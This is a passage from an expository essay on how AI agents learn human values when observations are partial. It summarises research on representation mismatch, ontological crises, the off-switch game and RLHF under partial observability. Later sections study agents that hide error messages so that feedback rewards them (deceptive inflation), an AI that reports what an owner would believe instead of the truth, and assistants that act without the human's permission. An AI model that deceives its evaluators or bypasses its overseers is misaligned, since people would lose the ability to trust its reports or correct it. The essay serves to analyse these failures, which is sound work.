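For the spam filter, the difference between guessing "spam" and guessing "not spam" is −1 when the message is spam and +1 when it isn't. Setting v to −1 and +1 for the two kinds of feedback from "don't know", and to 0 for everything else, meets the condition. If the filter can only guess, its feedback never varies, so the left side is the same for both outcomes. The right side still differs, so no choice of v meets the condition. The matched components fail similarly because no sum of a heat score and a pressure score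 equals 1 when the two results agree and 0 when they don't.

Lattimore and Szepesvári complete a classification of all finite games into four types. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Type | When it occurs | Growth of regret | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Rival actions can be compared without straying from them | √n | 1,000 |
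| Hard | Some comparison needs an action that is otherwise a waste | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Global observability fails | n | 1,000,000 |

The loss from asking, c, can change whether the spam filter's game is easy or hard. At c = 0.4, asking is the best choice when half the messages are spam, since a guess then has an average loss of 0.5. The game is easy because the filter can learn from an action that is sometimes the best choice. At c = 0.6, asking is never the best choice, so every question adds regret and the game is hard. Regret of n^(2/3) over n rounds is n^(−1/3) per round, the same cube root as in Kosoy's bound.

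Because the condition concerns only differences, a learner can sometimes choose well without knowing how well it is doing. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) consider a service that can answer a question with a weak language model at negligible cost or pay 1 to query a strong one. The service learns whether the two models agree only when it queries the strong one. They assume that the strong model is always right, which makes the game easy.

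Suppose instead that both models can be wrong, and that a wrong answer adds a loss of 5. If both make the same mistake, the service never finds out, but the weak model is still the better choice because the answers are equally bad and it is cheaper. Disagreement is more serious because the feedback is the same whichever model is right. The weak model's answer is worse by 4 if the strong model is right, and better by 6 if the weak model is right. Global observability therefore fails, and the game becomes hopeless.

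### When the agent does not survive

Instrumental states have an awkward consequence for an agent that may not survive. Kosoy describes a robot bodyguard that can stop an assassin's bullets only by blocking them with its own body. If the robot's purpose is to keep someone alive, blocking the bullets may well be the right thing to do.

Suppose we represent the robot's destruction as a special blank observation that it receives forever afterwards. "Destroyed, and the person lived" and "destroyed, and the person died" then produce identical observations, so they are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. The robot therefore can't prefer a sacrifice that saves the person to one that doesn't. Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the history as well as the instrumental state. Such a reward could give the robot credit for stepping in front of the person, but not for what happened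 next.

One option is to model the destroyed robot as a ghost that still observes the world but can no longer affect it. Kosoy considers this too fragile. Another is to allow unobservable rewards for the states after destruction and have the robot maximise expected utility under its prior beliefs. The robot can then value the person's survival, but there is no longer any guarantee that it will learn to act well. Kosoy prefers to add an advisor who may know which sacrifices are worthwhile, and to restrict unobservable rewards to the states after destruction. Kosoy thinks a learning guarantee is plausible in this case, but it remains unproved.

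### Whether people can value what they could never detect

People seem to care about some things they can never detect. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes a hypothetical ship launched to found a colony so far away that the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from coming back. The people who launched it would never learn whether the colonists were happy, but it still seems reasonable to make the effort for the colonists' sake.

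The essay also explains how this differs from caring about an undetectable deity. We believe in general laws because they explain much of what we observe, and those laws imply that the ship continues to exist after it passes out of reach, so we need no special belief about the ship. Believing that it vanished at the horizon would require an extra law for which there is no evidence, and believing in the deity would require a similar unsupported addition.

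This argument fits the mathematics of the lever example, where the average regret was 4.5 because the agent considered the two worlds equally likely. If the agent has good reason to be 99% sure that the left lever is the right one, it pulls left and its expected regret is 1% of 9, or 0.09. It still can't learn anything about the deity from observation, so its choice depends entirely on its prior beliefs, and those need to be well founded. Its beliefs about the colony rest on tested physics, but any preference between the levers in the deity example would be arbitrary.

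Learning agents can make the same kind of inference. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) train a simulated plant-watering robot that sees its rewards only in some situations. The robot fits a neural network to the rewards it has seen and uses the network to predict the others. It can behave near-optimally even in environments that count as unsolvable for an agent that has to learn each reward separately. But the network can also extend a pattern to situations where the pattern is false, and the robot will see no reward there to correct the error. To guard against this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward models and choose a policy that does well according to the most pessimistic of them.

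A reader of the essay on invisible things suggests a harsher case, in which a sealed box tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. If nothing the agent could do would ever reveal what was inside, the occupied box and an empty one are the same instrumental state, and an agent whose rewards attach only to instrumental states is indifferent between them. Hardly anyone would accept that indifference. Instrumental rewards therefore describe what an agent can learn to pursue without relying on its prior beliefs better than they describe what people care about. A designer who adopts them to make learning possible also builds an agent that places no value on the person in the box.

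## When the agent has the information but divides the world differently

An agent can have every fact it needs but represent those facts in a form that does not match the categories people use to decide what they want. Its state representation is missing nothing, so there is no representation loss, but the agent may still do badly.

Suppose a warehouse has a north belt and a south belt, each carrying equal numbers of sturdy and fragile crates. One robot's scanner labels crates "sturdy" or "fragile". Another robot's scanner labels sturdy crates on the north belt and fragile crates on the south belt "blue", and all others "green". Each robot knows which belt it is on, so the second can work out from the colour label whether a crate is fragile. The two robots therefore have the same information, and either could earn the owner 7 per crate.

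Now let the owner give feedback on the north belt only, and then move both robots to the south belt, where each applies the rule it has learned. The robot with the ordinary labels still earns 7. The other robot has learned to handle blue crates fast and green crates slowly. On the south belt the blue crates are the fragile ones, so it earns

½ × (−30) + ½ × 4 = −13

A robot with no scanner would earn 4. The robot with unusual labels can still achieve as much as it could with ordinary ones, but it infers different things from limited feedback. The example adapts a puzzle about induction by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

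The robot arm in *Beyond Information Sufficiency* is a real example of the form of information affecting performance. Its success rate differed by more than 60 percentage points between two equally informative sets of inputs. With positions in space as inputs, the arm learned faster in simulation, and what it learned worked on the physical robot without further training. With joint-based inputs, it failed. The mismatch was between the arm's observations and its commands, and didn't involve any human concepts. The result comes from one reaching task and one learning algorithm, so it shows that form can matter a great deal, but not how often it does.

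### The pointers problem

Human values raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth models a person as an agent who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximise expected utility. Most of the variables in that model, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, are *latent variables*, which the person infers rather than observes directly. The person's utility depends on the true values of these variables rather than the person's estimates of them. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether this is true.

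The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. There seems to be an answer for trees, because they form a pattern that occurs in many places and examining one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different model could recognise that pattern. The problem probably has no answer for ghosts. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants them to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but an accurate model of the world contains nothing for that wish to refer to.

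This leaves an AI with two poor options. If it uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong. If it uses its own, that model may not define the variables that the person's utility depends on.

If a person cares about the happiness of ghosts and ghosts do not exist, no action affects that happiness, so the AI can ignore that part of the person's utility. Concepts that are partly right are harder to handle. A patient in an earlier century who asked a doctor to balance the four humours wanted something that does not exist, but a doctor who therefore did nothing would have failed the patient. Somebody has to judge that health is the nearest real thing to what the patient meant, and the patient's own model may not be enough to decide this.

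The problem remains even if the AI asks people what they want. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world lower if they see mass graves in the news, but not if the pictures don't show the killings, so the AI may conclude that they prefer killings to stay out of the news. If the AI asks them to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern person's. Watching how people behave is also not enough, because the AI can't infer from a person's choices how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

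### When a better model leaves the goal undefined

An agent can run into the same problem without any human involved, by improving its own model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. Suppose designers tell an agent with a classical model of physics to keep a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs would prevent the crisis, since those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because the agent may manipulate its inputs, as the robot with the microphone did.

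De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal into the new model. A map φ gives, for each state in the new model, a probability for each state in the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. To find φ, a search adjusts both φ and a second map, from old states to new ones, until each model can be used in place of the other. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should match the new model's own prediction. The two models' predictions about sensor readings must also match.

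De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten searches matches each end to the same end of the old corridor, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

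The translation would have been more doubtful with a different goal. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent in the third of the four cells, which is two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, these two descriptions fit different cells. The same map gives the middle cell a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth cell a utility of 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. If the designers meant "two steps from the left", that is the wrong cell, but no one could have learned this from the old model, and the designers may never have had a reason to choose between the two descriptions.

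De Blanc offers the method as a starting point. It applies only to models with finitely many states, is impractical for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

### Two translations that usually agree

Paul Christiano describes the mismatch between a person and an AI in similar terms. The person's model has a set of states S and the AI's has a different set, S′, but both predict the same observations, such as a video feed. People want a map c that translates states in S′ into states in S. To answer a question, the AI works out what is probably happening according to its own model, applies c, and gives the answer that is true in the resulting state.

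The AI might instead learn another map, c*, which predicts what the person would observe and then what the person would conclude from it. Suppose the owner checks the crates by video, and someone has placed a photograph of intact goods in front of the camera. The real goods are broken, and the AI's world model represents this. With c the AI answers "broken", but with c* it answers "intact". The two maps agree whenever the video is accurate, so training on ordinary days cannot distinguish them. The AI can compute c* from the two world models alone, whereas c may be something complicated that it has to learn as well. Christiano therefore worries that training would favour c*, though he is not certain that c* is simpler. He also stresses that real human thinking does not work as the set-up assumes.

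Even c discards information. If the person's model doesn't include bacteria, c drops them, and illness looks random. Christiano tentatively regards this as less serious, because events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand. An AI that correctly reports that the owner will fall ill has conveyed most of what matters, even if the owner has no concept of the cause.

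Giving the agent perfect sensors would not solve any of these problems. An agent that knew the position of every atom in a crate would still have to work out which arrangements the owner counts as broken, since a smashed plate and a new jigsaw are both in pieces but only the plate is broken. It might have more ontological crises, because better data can show that its old model was wrong. It would know about the photograph in front of the camera, but if it had learned c*, it would still report what the owner would believe. Better sensors for the owner would correct that last error, but would not settle what "broken" means.

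### Mistaking what a person notices for what a person wants

An AI that learns values from people's behaviour can go wrong by assuming that they represent the situation as it does. Rane and colleagues study this using *construals*, the simplified versions of a task that people use to plan with less effort. For example, someone who doesn't know about bike lanes may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that this person knows about bike lanes may infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

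Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, makes this assumption. It supposes that the person plans with the true transition probabilities T, and asks which reward R best explains the observed path ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

Rane and colleagues add a second unknown, the transition probabilities T̃ in the person's construal:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

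They give an upper bound on how far apart, in true value, the policies learned with and without construals can be:

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, and d is the largest total difference between T and T̃ for any state and action, which can be at most 2. Suppose γ is 0.9, R_max is 1 and the person mistakes an open doorway for a wall. Then d is 2 and the bound is 180. But the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20 in this case, so the bound allows a large loss but doesn't prove that one occurs.

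Their simulations are better evidence. The mazes contain blue blocks, some with lighter notches that a person can walk through, and each maze has a pink goal and a yellow one. In the hardest scenario, a simulated person prefers pink but treats the notches as solid. In one of three mazes, the person can still reach the pink goal and goes there. In the other two, the person goes to the yellow goal instead. An observer that infers only the reward concludes, confidently and wrongly, that the person prefers yellow, while one that also infers the construal gets the preference right. In the three easier scenarios, both observers do about equally well.

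Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. At least 98% answered correctly in the easier scenarios and 70% in the hardest. The participants' answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the observer that infers construals and at 0.757 with those of the other observer, but each figure is based on only four scenarios. The instructions had also told participants that people might overlook the notches.

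The observer has a complete model of the maze but a mistaken model of the person. An observer that also took the notches for walls would have judged this person correctly, because it would have treated the pink goal as out of reach in two of the mazes. Knowing more about the world can introduce an error unless the observer also allows for what the person doesn't know. The experimenters knew in advance which feature of the mazes people might miss. In other settings people could miss countless features, and Rane and colleagues accept that a fixed list like theirs would not be enough.

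### Similar actions and moral mistakes

An AI may also group actions differently from people, which affects what it learns from praise and blame. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with an agent that has to learn moral scores for 50 actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chooses from ten randomly selected actions and receives a noisy version of the chosen action's score. Its representation is a fixed table of how similar each pair of actions is. After a penalty for one action, the agent lowers its estimates for similar ones, so if its table lists stealing sweets as similar to stealing a bicycle, a penalty for stealing sweets may be enough to teach it that stealing a bicycle is wrong.

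They work out the simplest case in full. Suppose the agent knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions whose similarity to each other is p. If a new action has similarity g to both, and every action has similarity 1 to itself, the agent predicts a score of

g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

With both known scores at −2, p = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the prediction is −1.6. An agent that puts g at 0.1 predicts about −0.3 and has little reason to avoid the action. Putting p at 0 is an equally large mistake but changes the prediction less, to −2.4. Wynn and colleagues derive the same pattern for larger sets of actions, where misjudging how new actions relate to familiar ones does more harm than misjudging how the familiar ones relate to each other.

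They measure *representational alignment* as the rank correlation between the agent's similarities and the human ones, so 1 means the same ordering. In their simulations, they calculated the correct similarities directly from the actions' moral scores, then degraded them by replacing some of the scores with random numbers and recalculating the table. Over more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, agents with lower alignment earned less reward and took more immoral actions. Below a certain level of alignment, the agents did worse than a standard algorithm that does not use the similarities, so, like the robot with the blue and green labels, they would have done better to ignore their representation.

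This decline is expected, because the correct table was built from the scores the agent had to learn, so scrambling it removed the answers. The tests with real human judgments are more informative, since Wynn and colleagues collected ratings of similarity and morality separately. They took the agents' similarities from a range of language models, trained each agent on 25 actions and tested it on the other 25. Agents with more human-like similarities earned more and took fewer immoral actions in both training and testing. Results were similar for ten kinds of value judgment, except that alignment had no significant effect on predicting how difficult people would find unfamiliar actions. Human similarities do not help with every task, since they were not the best choice in a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in an action's description.

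Wynn and colleagues suggest that in more complex settings, misaligned representations will place "an upper bound on value alignment", but their experiments only show a limit when feedback is scarce. An agent that could tell all 50 actions apart could learn the score of each one with enough feedback on it, however strangely the agent judged their similarity. The agents fell short because they had only 1,000 steps and no feedback on the 25 test actions. This limit is still serious for an agent that must act well the first time it meets a new situation, and more feedback on familiar situations may not remove it.

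### Whether dividing up the world is part of valuing

The discussion so far has treated values and categories as separate, where the owner supplies the values and the robot has to find categories that fit them. Reinforcement learning also separates the state representation from the reward function. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) explores the alternative that both emerge together from an agent's goal. Aronowitz (2024) also challenges this separation in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, arguing that the way people divide up possibilities is part of what they value.

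Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She sincerely rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself which of the two to have. If she had asked a different question, such as whether to eat something spicy, she might have chosen a different lunch. If values consist only of current rewards, Masha's values are entirely secular and her categories are out of date. Aronowitz thinks she is ambivalent and that part of her still values her former way of life.

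The case for this view depends on where categories come from. A designer who builds a robot for hedge mazes can fix its reward first, then choose the representation that produces the best plans, taking into account how much computation they take. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only walks the maze does not. Such a robot's categories only reflect its values. Human categories also have other sources. French speakers are more likely than German speakers to perceive a new event when someone changes direction, and Masha's categories come from values she has given up. Aronowitz concludes that categories like these contain information about a person's values that current rewards do not, and that they should count as part of valuing because they also guide action.

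One might object that a trace of an old value is not itself a value, just as an accent shows where someone grew up rather than where they live now. Factual beliefs also guide action, and we do not count them as values. Aronowitz's better argument is that caring about someone partly consists of paying attention to what affects them. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza wants to protect birds and knows that a window's coating matters more to them than the number of panes, but he still treats his choice as one between single-pane and double-pane windows. If he never considered coatings in any decision, we might well doubt how much he cared. A single bad purchase is weaker evidence, and "careless" seems a fairer description of him than "ambivalent".

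De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, rejects equating reward with value for a different reason. If people ultimately wanted reward signals, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. De Font-Reaulx instead treats the signals as evidence of what a person really wants, so the button would just produce misleading evidence. In the formal version, what a person really wants is still a function of states, so the account takes the division into states as given and does not settle the dispute over Masha.

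If Masha's values are just her current rewards, an AI that plans her meals should drop the question about meat and dairy, but if Aronowitz is right, it should ask her before dropping it.

### Whether representations have to come first

Takahashi puts state representations before values only in the order of operation, and accepts that values can come first in deciding what is worth noticing or protecting. But two parties can compare or act on a value judgment only if each can use the other's representation of the situation, though they don't need to have the same one. On this view, training an AI on human preferences adjusts only its values, and works only where its representations are already compatible with people's.

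The paper is conceptual and has no experiments supporting this order. The maze experiments are partial evidence against it, because the successful observer inferred the construal and the reward together. The person went to the pink goal in the one maze where it was reachable, which helped the observer infer that they had overlooked the notches in the others. This suggests that an observer has to understand someone's concepts to learn their values from behaviour, but not that it has to finish understanding them first.

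Outcome alignment sometimes doesn't require shared concepts. If every thin-walled container in a warehouse is fragile and every thick-walled one is sturdy, a robot that handles the thin-walled ones slowly will do what the owner wants without any concept of fragility. The missing concept matters only when the warehouse receives something like thin-walled plastic containers, which are sturdy but which the robot would still handle slowly.

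Takahashi also proposes a measure of what translation loses, called *transformation loss*. It is the information that the original representation carries about some target, minus the information that remains after translation. Suppose the owner knows which crates are fragile, which is 1 bit of information per crate, and the translated version is right 80% of the time. About 0.28 bits per crate remain, so the transformation loss is about 0.72 bits. But the number of bits lost is a poor guide to how much the loss matters. In this example, the remaining information is useless to the owner, because a single 80% reading never justifies fast handling.

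The main reply to Takahashi is that a rich enough model can translate between representations, so nobody has to align them beforehand. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites some encouraging evidence: babies learn new words from a handful of examples, neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks largely converge on similar representations. The paper also proves a result about when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains the first agent's concept.

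In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable such that, once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if X₁ alone determines hers and X₂ alone does too. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets these conditions a *natural latent*.

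The proof has two parts. If each observable determines Alice's variable, her variable is information the two observables share. Bob's variable must contain all shared information, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Alice's guarantee has to hold in both cases, so each observable must determine her variable.

For example, suppose two drinking glasses come from the same crate and only their material connects them. You can tell the material from either glass, so any model that accounts for the connection must contain the material in some form. Now suppose Alice's variable also records whether the first glass is cracked. You can't tell this from the second glass, and Bob can account for the connection without it. The guarantee therefore covers "made of glass" but not "cracked", even though the crate's owner most wants to know about cracks.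 Bob may still know about the crack, but Alice can't be certain that he does.

The theorem allows small departures from its conditions, but Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observables in question. An AI that understands some part of the world much better than people do will not meet that requirement there. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. A model rich enough to contain c can usually compute c* too, and people can tell the two apart only when they can find out the truth for themselves.

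The reply is therefore right that a mismatch of concepts need not set a limit that applies to every learning algorithm. When the agent's representation already determines what people care about, some policy based on that representation performs as well as the best policy with full observation, and the agent may find it with better feedback or a better learning method. The robot with the blue and green labels could correct its rule after smashing one crate on the south belt, if its designers had left it able to learn. If the first mistake would be irreversible, the robot would need the right categories before it started.

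## When a human sees what the agent does not

Instead of learning from its own breakages, a robot can turn to someone who already knows what is in the crate. Suppose a worker beside the belt can tell fragile crates from sturdy ones, and consulting the worker costs the owner 1 per crate in lost time. The robot now has a third option:

| | Sturdy crate | Fragile crate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast handling | +10 | −30 | −10 |
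| Slow handling | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Leave it to the worker | +9 | +3 | +6 |

The robot still can't tell the crates apart, so it treats them all the same way. It earns 6 instead of 4 because the effect of leaving a crate to the worker depends on the contents. The bound on merged states still holds, but it applies to a given set of actions, and adding this one raises V_Z from 4 to 6. Without the penalty for consulting the worker, the last row would be 10 and 4, which ties for best in both columns. The same action would then be optimal in both merged states, so premise 2 would be false and the robot would have no representation loss, even though it still couldn't tell the crates apart.

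The worker has to be reliable. A worker who is right with probability q about either kind of crate is like a sensor of that accuracy, so following the worker's advice earns 20q − 13, minus 1 for asking. The total is more than 4 only if q is above 0.9.

The robot's own sensor can help it decide when to ask. With the 90% sensor, the robot earns an average of 5 if it never asks and 6 if it always asks. After the label "sturdy", asking is worth 8.4 and going fast without asking is worth 6. After the label "fragile", asking is worth 3.6 and going slowly is worth 4. The best policy is therefore to ask only about crates labelled "sturdy", which earns 6.2 on average. These crates are probably safe, but they are also the ones the robot would otherwise handle fast.

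A robot will ask only if it recognises that it might be wrong. If it mistakenly believes that 98% of crates are sturdy, it expects 9.2 from fast handling and 8.88 from asking, so it handles the crates fast without asking and earns −10. A worker who watches the belt and can slow the arm down would prevent this. If watching also costs 1 per crate, the owner gets 6 whatever the robot believes.

### When each party knows something

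The worker knows everything that matters about a crate. Often, though, the human and the agent each know something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, using an example they call the File Deletion game.

A human wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is equally likely to be written for the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"), and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, drop it, or wait and let the human decide. Both parties want the highest payoff, which is 0 if nobody runs the code and otherwise depends on the match:

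| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, but legacy code fails harmlessly on the new one. The result depends on how the human and the agent divide the decision.

- **The assistant decides alone.** Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, so it runs that. Modern code is worth (−5 + 5)/2 = 0, so it makes no difference whether it runs that. The expected payoff is ½ × 1 = 0.5.
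- **The assistant always waits.** On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human approves. The expected payoff is ½ × 2 = 1.
- **The assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits with modern code.** The human approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75.
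- **They share what they know.** They run the code only when it matches the system, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Garber and colleagues show that the arrangement worth 1.75 is the only optimal one if the parties can't communicate. It works partly because the assistant waits only when the code is modern, so a human who has to decide can infer that it is.

The original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) assumed that the human knew everything the assistant knew. Under that assumption, an assistant with the human's goals never had a reason to bypass a rational human. In the File Deletion game, the goals are still identical and the human is perfectly rational, but the best assistant acts without permission half the time. Garber and colleagues caution that acting without permission may be undesirable if the payoffs leave out some of what the human cares about.

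### Who should decide

In some cases one party can safely make every decision. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observations *redundant* if they add nothing about the state to what the human has observed:

P(state | human's observation, assistant's observation) = P(state | human's observation)

The assistant's observations are redundant if they are a garbling of the human's, meaning the human could simulate them by adding noise to their own. Garber and colleagues prove that there is then an optimal arrangement in which the assistant always waits for the human. If instead the human's observations are redundant, there is one in which the assistant never waits. Leaving the decision to the better-informed party loses nothing, because that party can reproduce anything the other would have contributed, even without knowing the full state. For example, a worker looking at a crate through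 a dirty window can still decide alone if the robot has only a blurred copy of the same view.

If one party tells the other everything it has observed, the other has both sets of observations and can make the decision. In the File Deletion game, the human can tell the assistant the version number and let it decide, or the assistant can tell the human the type of code and let the human decide. A single yes-or-no message in either direction is enough to reach a payoff of 2.

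These results assume that the agent loses nothing by consulting the human. In the warehouse, the worker knows everything that the 90% sensor could reveal, but the robot still does best to act alone on crates labelled "fragile", because it would lose more by asking than it would gain from the answer.

Even when neither party's observations are redundant, better information for either of them never lowers the best joint payoff. "Better" means that the parties could recover the old observations by each adding noise to their own new ones, perhaps using a random number they both know. The argument for a single agent then applies to the pair. Garber and colleagues take the full result from Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), who also proved a converse like Blackwell's.

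Losing detail can raise the best payoff if the parties don't add noise separately. Suppose a device reads both observations in the File Deletion game, shows the human only whether the code matches the system, and shows the assistant nothing. The device discards detail, but it raises the best payoff from 1.75 to 2 because it also gives the human information from the assistant's observation.

Although better information can't lower the best payoff, it can change who should decide, and not always in the direction one would expect. In a second version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

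| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. The human approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the human can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and wait only with type B. The human then refuses if the version is 1.0. The code runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the expected payoff is 8/6, or about 1.33. If the assistant still waited every time, the expected payoff would be 7/6, or about 1.17.

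An assistant can consult a human less often when the human is better informed. Garber and colleagues find that this can also happen when the assistant knows less or can send more messages. Designers therefore can't rely on informing people better, or on letting the assistant tell them more, to make it more deferential.

The guarantee about joint payoffs also requires the human to consider when the assistant chooses to wait. A human who ignores this judges each request by averaging over all cases, including those in which the assistant would never have asked. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a human more information can lower the payoff.

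### Shared goals over many steps

The File Deletion game ends after one decision. Emmons and colleagues study longer interactions, which they model as *partially observable assistance games*. The human and the assistant share a reward function, but only the human knows exactly what it is. Each has private observations and can act in ways that change what the other observes. The assistant might therefore take an action that leaves the human less informed.

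The theorem extends to this setting the rule that information never has negative value. Every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere with the human's observations. A policy interferes if, at some step, another policy would have had the same effects on the world and on rewards but given the human more informative observations.

The theorem is about whole policies because a single action can be misleading. Suppose an assistant removes some versions from a list of available software before the human sees it. Taken alone, this hides information. But if the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, the shorter list shows which ones will, which the full list would not.

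The proof starts with an optimal pair in which the assistant does interfere, and switches the assistant to the more informative policy. By the same argument about adding noise, the expected reward doesn't fall. There may be infinitely many policies, so Emmons and colleagues also have to rule out an endless series of improvements.

The theorem requires the two parties to share a reward function and play an optimal pair of policies, so the human must know the agent's policy and respond optimally to it. It guarantees that a suitable pair exists, but finding an optimal pair is intractable in general.

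### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Many AI systems learn from people who don't know their policies and see only part of what they do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce behaviour that they would rate highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an early analysis of what happens when the agent sees everything and the people judging it do not.

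In their model, a sequence of events s has a true value G(s), but the human sees only the observations o(s). The human forms a belief B about what happened and judges by the expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the human saw everything, so instead of G it learns how good events look:

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

The main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The values below are illustrative, and each attempt succeeds half the time.

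| What happens | What the human sees | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds | A success message | 6 |
| It fails and the error is visible | An error message | −2 |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | An empty log | −4 |
| The agent doesn't try | An empty log | 0 |

Trying openly is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−2) = 2, and trying with errors hidden is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1. Now suppose that a human who sees an empty log thinks there is a probability p that it conceals a failure. The log then looks worth −4p, so hiding errors looks worth

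½ × 6 + ½ × (−4p) = 3 − 2p

If p is below ½, this is more than 2, and the feedback trains the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues calculate a similar threshold for their version of the example. In simulations, the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly where they predicted.

In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better by making people overestimate it more. In the opposite failure, *overjustification*, the agent gives up real value so that people underestimate it less. This is like a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone on planning.

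Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways to go wrong in their setting, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose one policy looks best but isn't, and another is best but doesn't look it. Then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The reason is simple. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

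The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the other policy, so its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

The problem would disappear if the human knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, because the errors would cancel out on average. Emmons and colleagues' theorem relies on the same kind of knowledge, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic for people who give feedback.

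### Allowing for what the human saw

A learning system might do better if it knew what the human had seen and believed. Lang and colleagues show that this knowledge helps but may not be enough, even with unlimited comparisons, because two value functions produce identical feedback if their expected values differ by the same constant under every belief the human forms.

Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. A human who sees a success message thinks it 90% likely that errors would have been visible. If x is the value of success with errors visible and y the value of success with errors hidden, the feedback reveals only the average:

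0.9x + 0.1y = 6

The true values may be x = 6 and y = 6, but x = 5 and y = 15 fit the comparisons equally well, and more comparisons can't rule them out. A system that learned the second pair would have a strong incentive to hide errors. No learning algorithm can reliably find the true values without some further assumption about what people value.

Sometimes other constraints remove the ambiguity, such as the requirement that a sequence's value equal the sum of its states' rewards. In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the human's limited view found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous.

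In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) develop this approach further. They consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to entire sequences of events, so they assume instead that people think in terms of features. The true value of a sequence is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback is the same weighted sum, but uses the features they believe are present.

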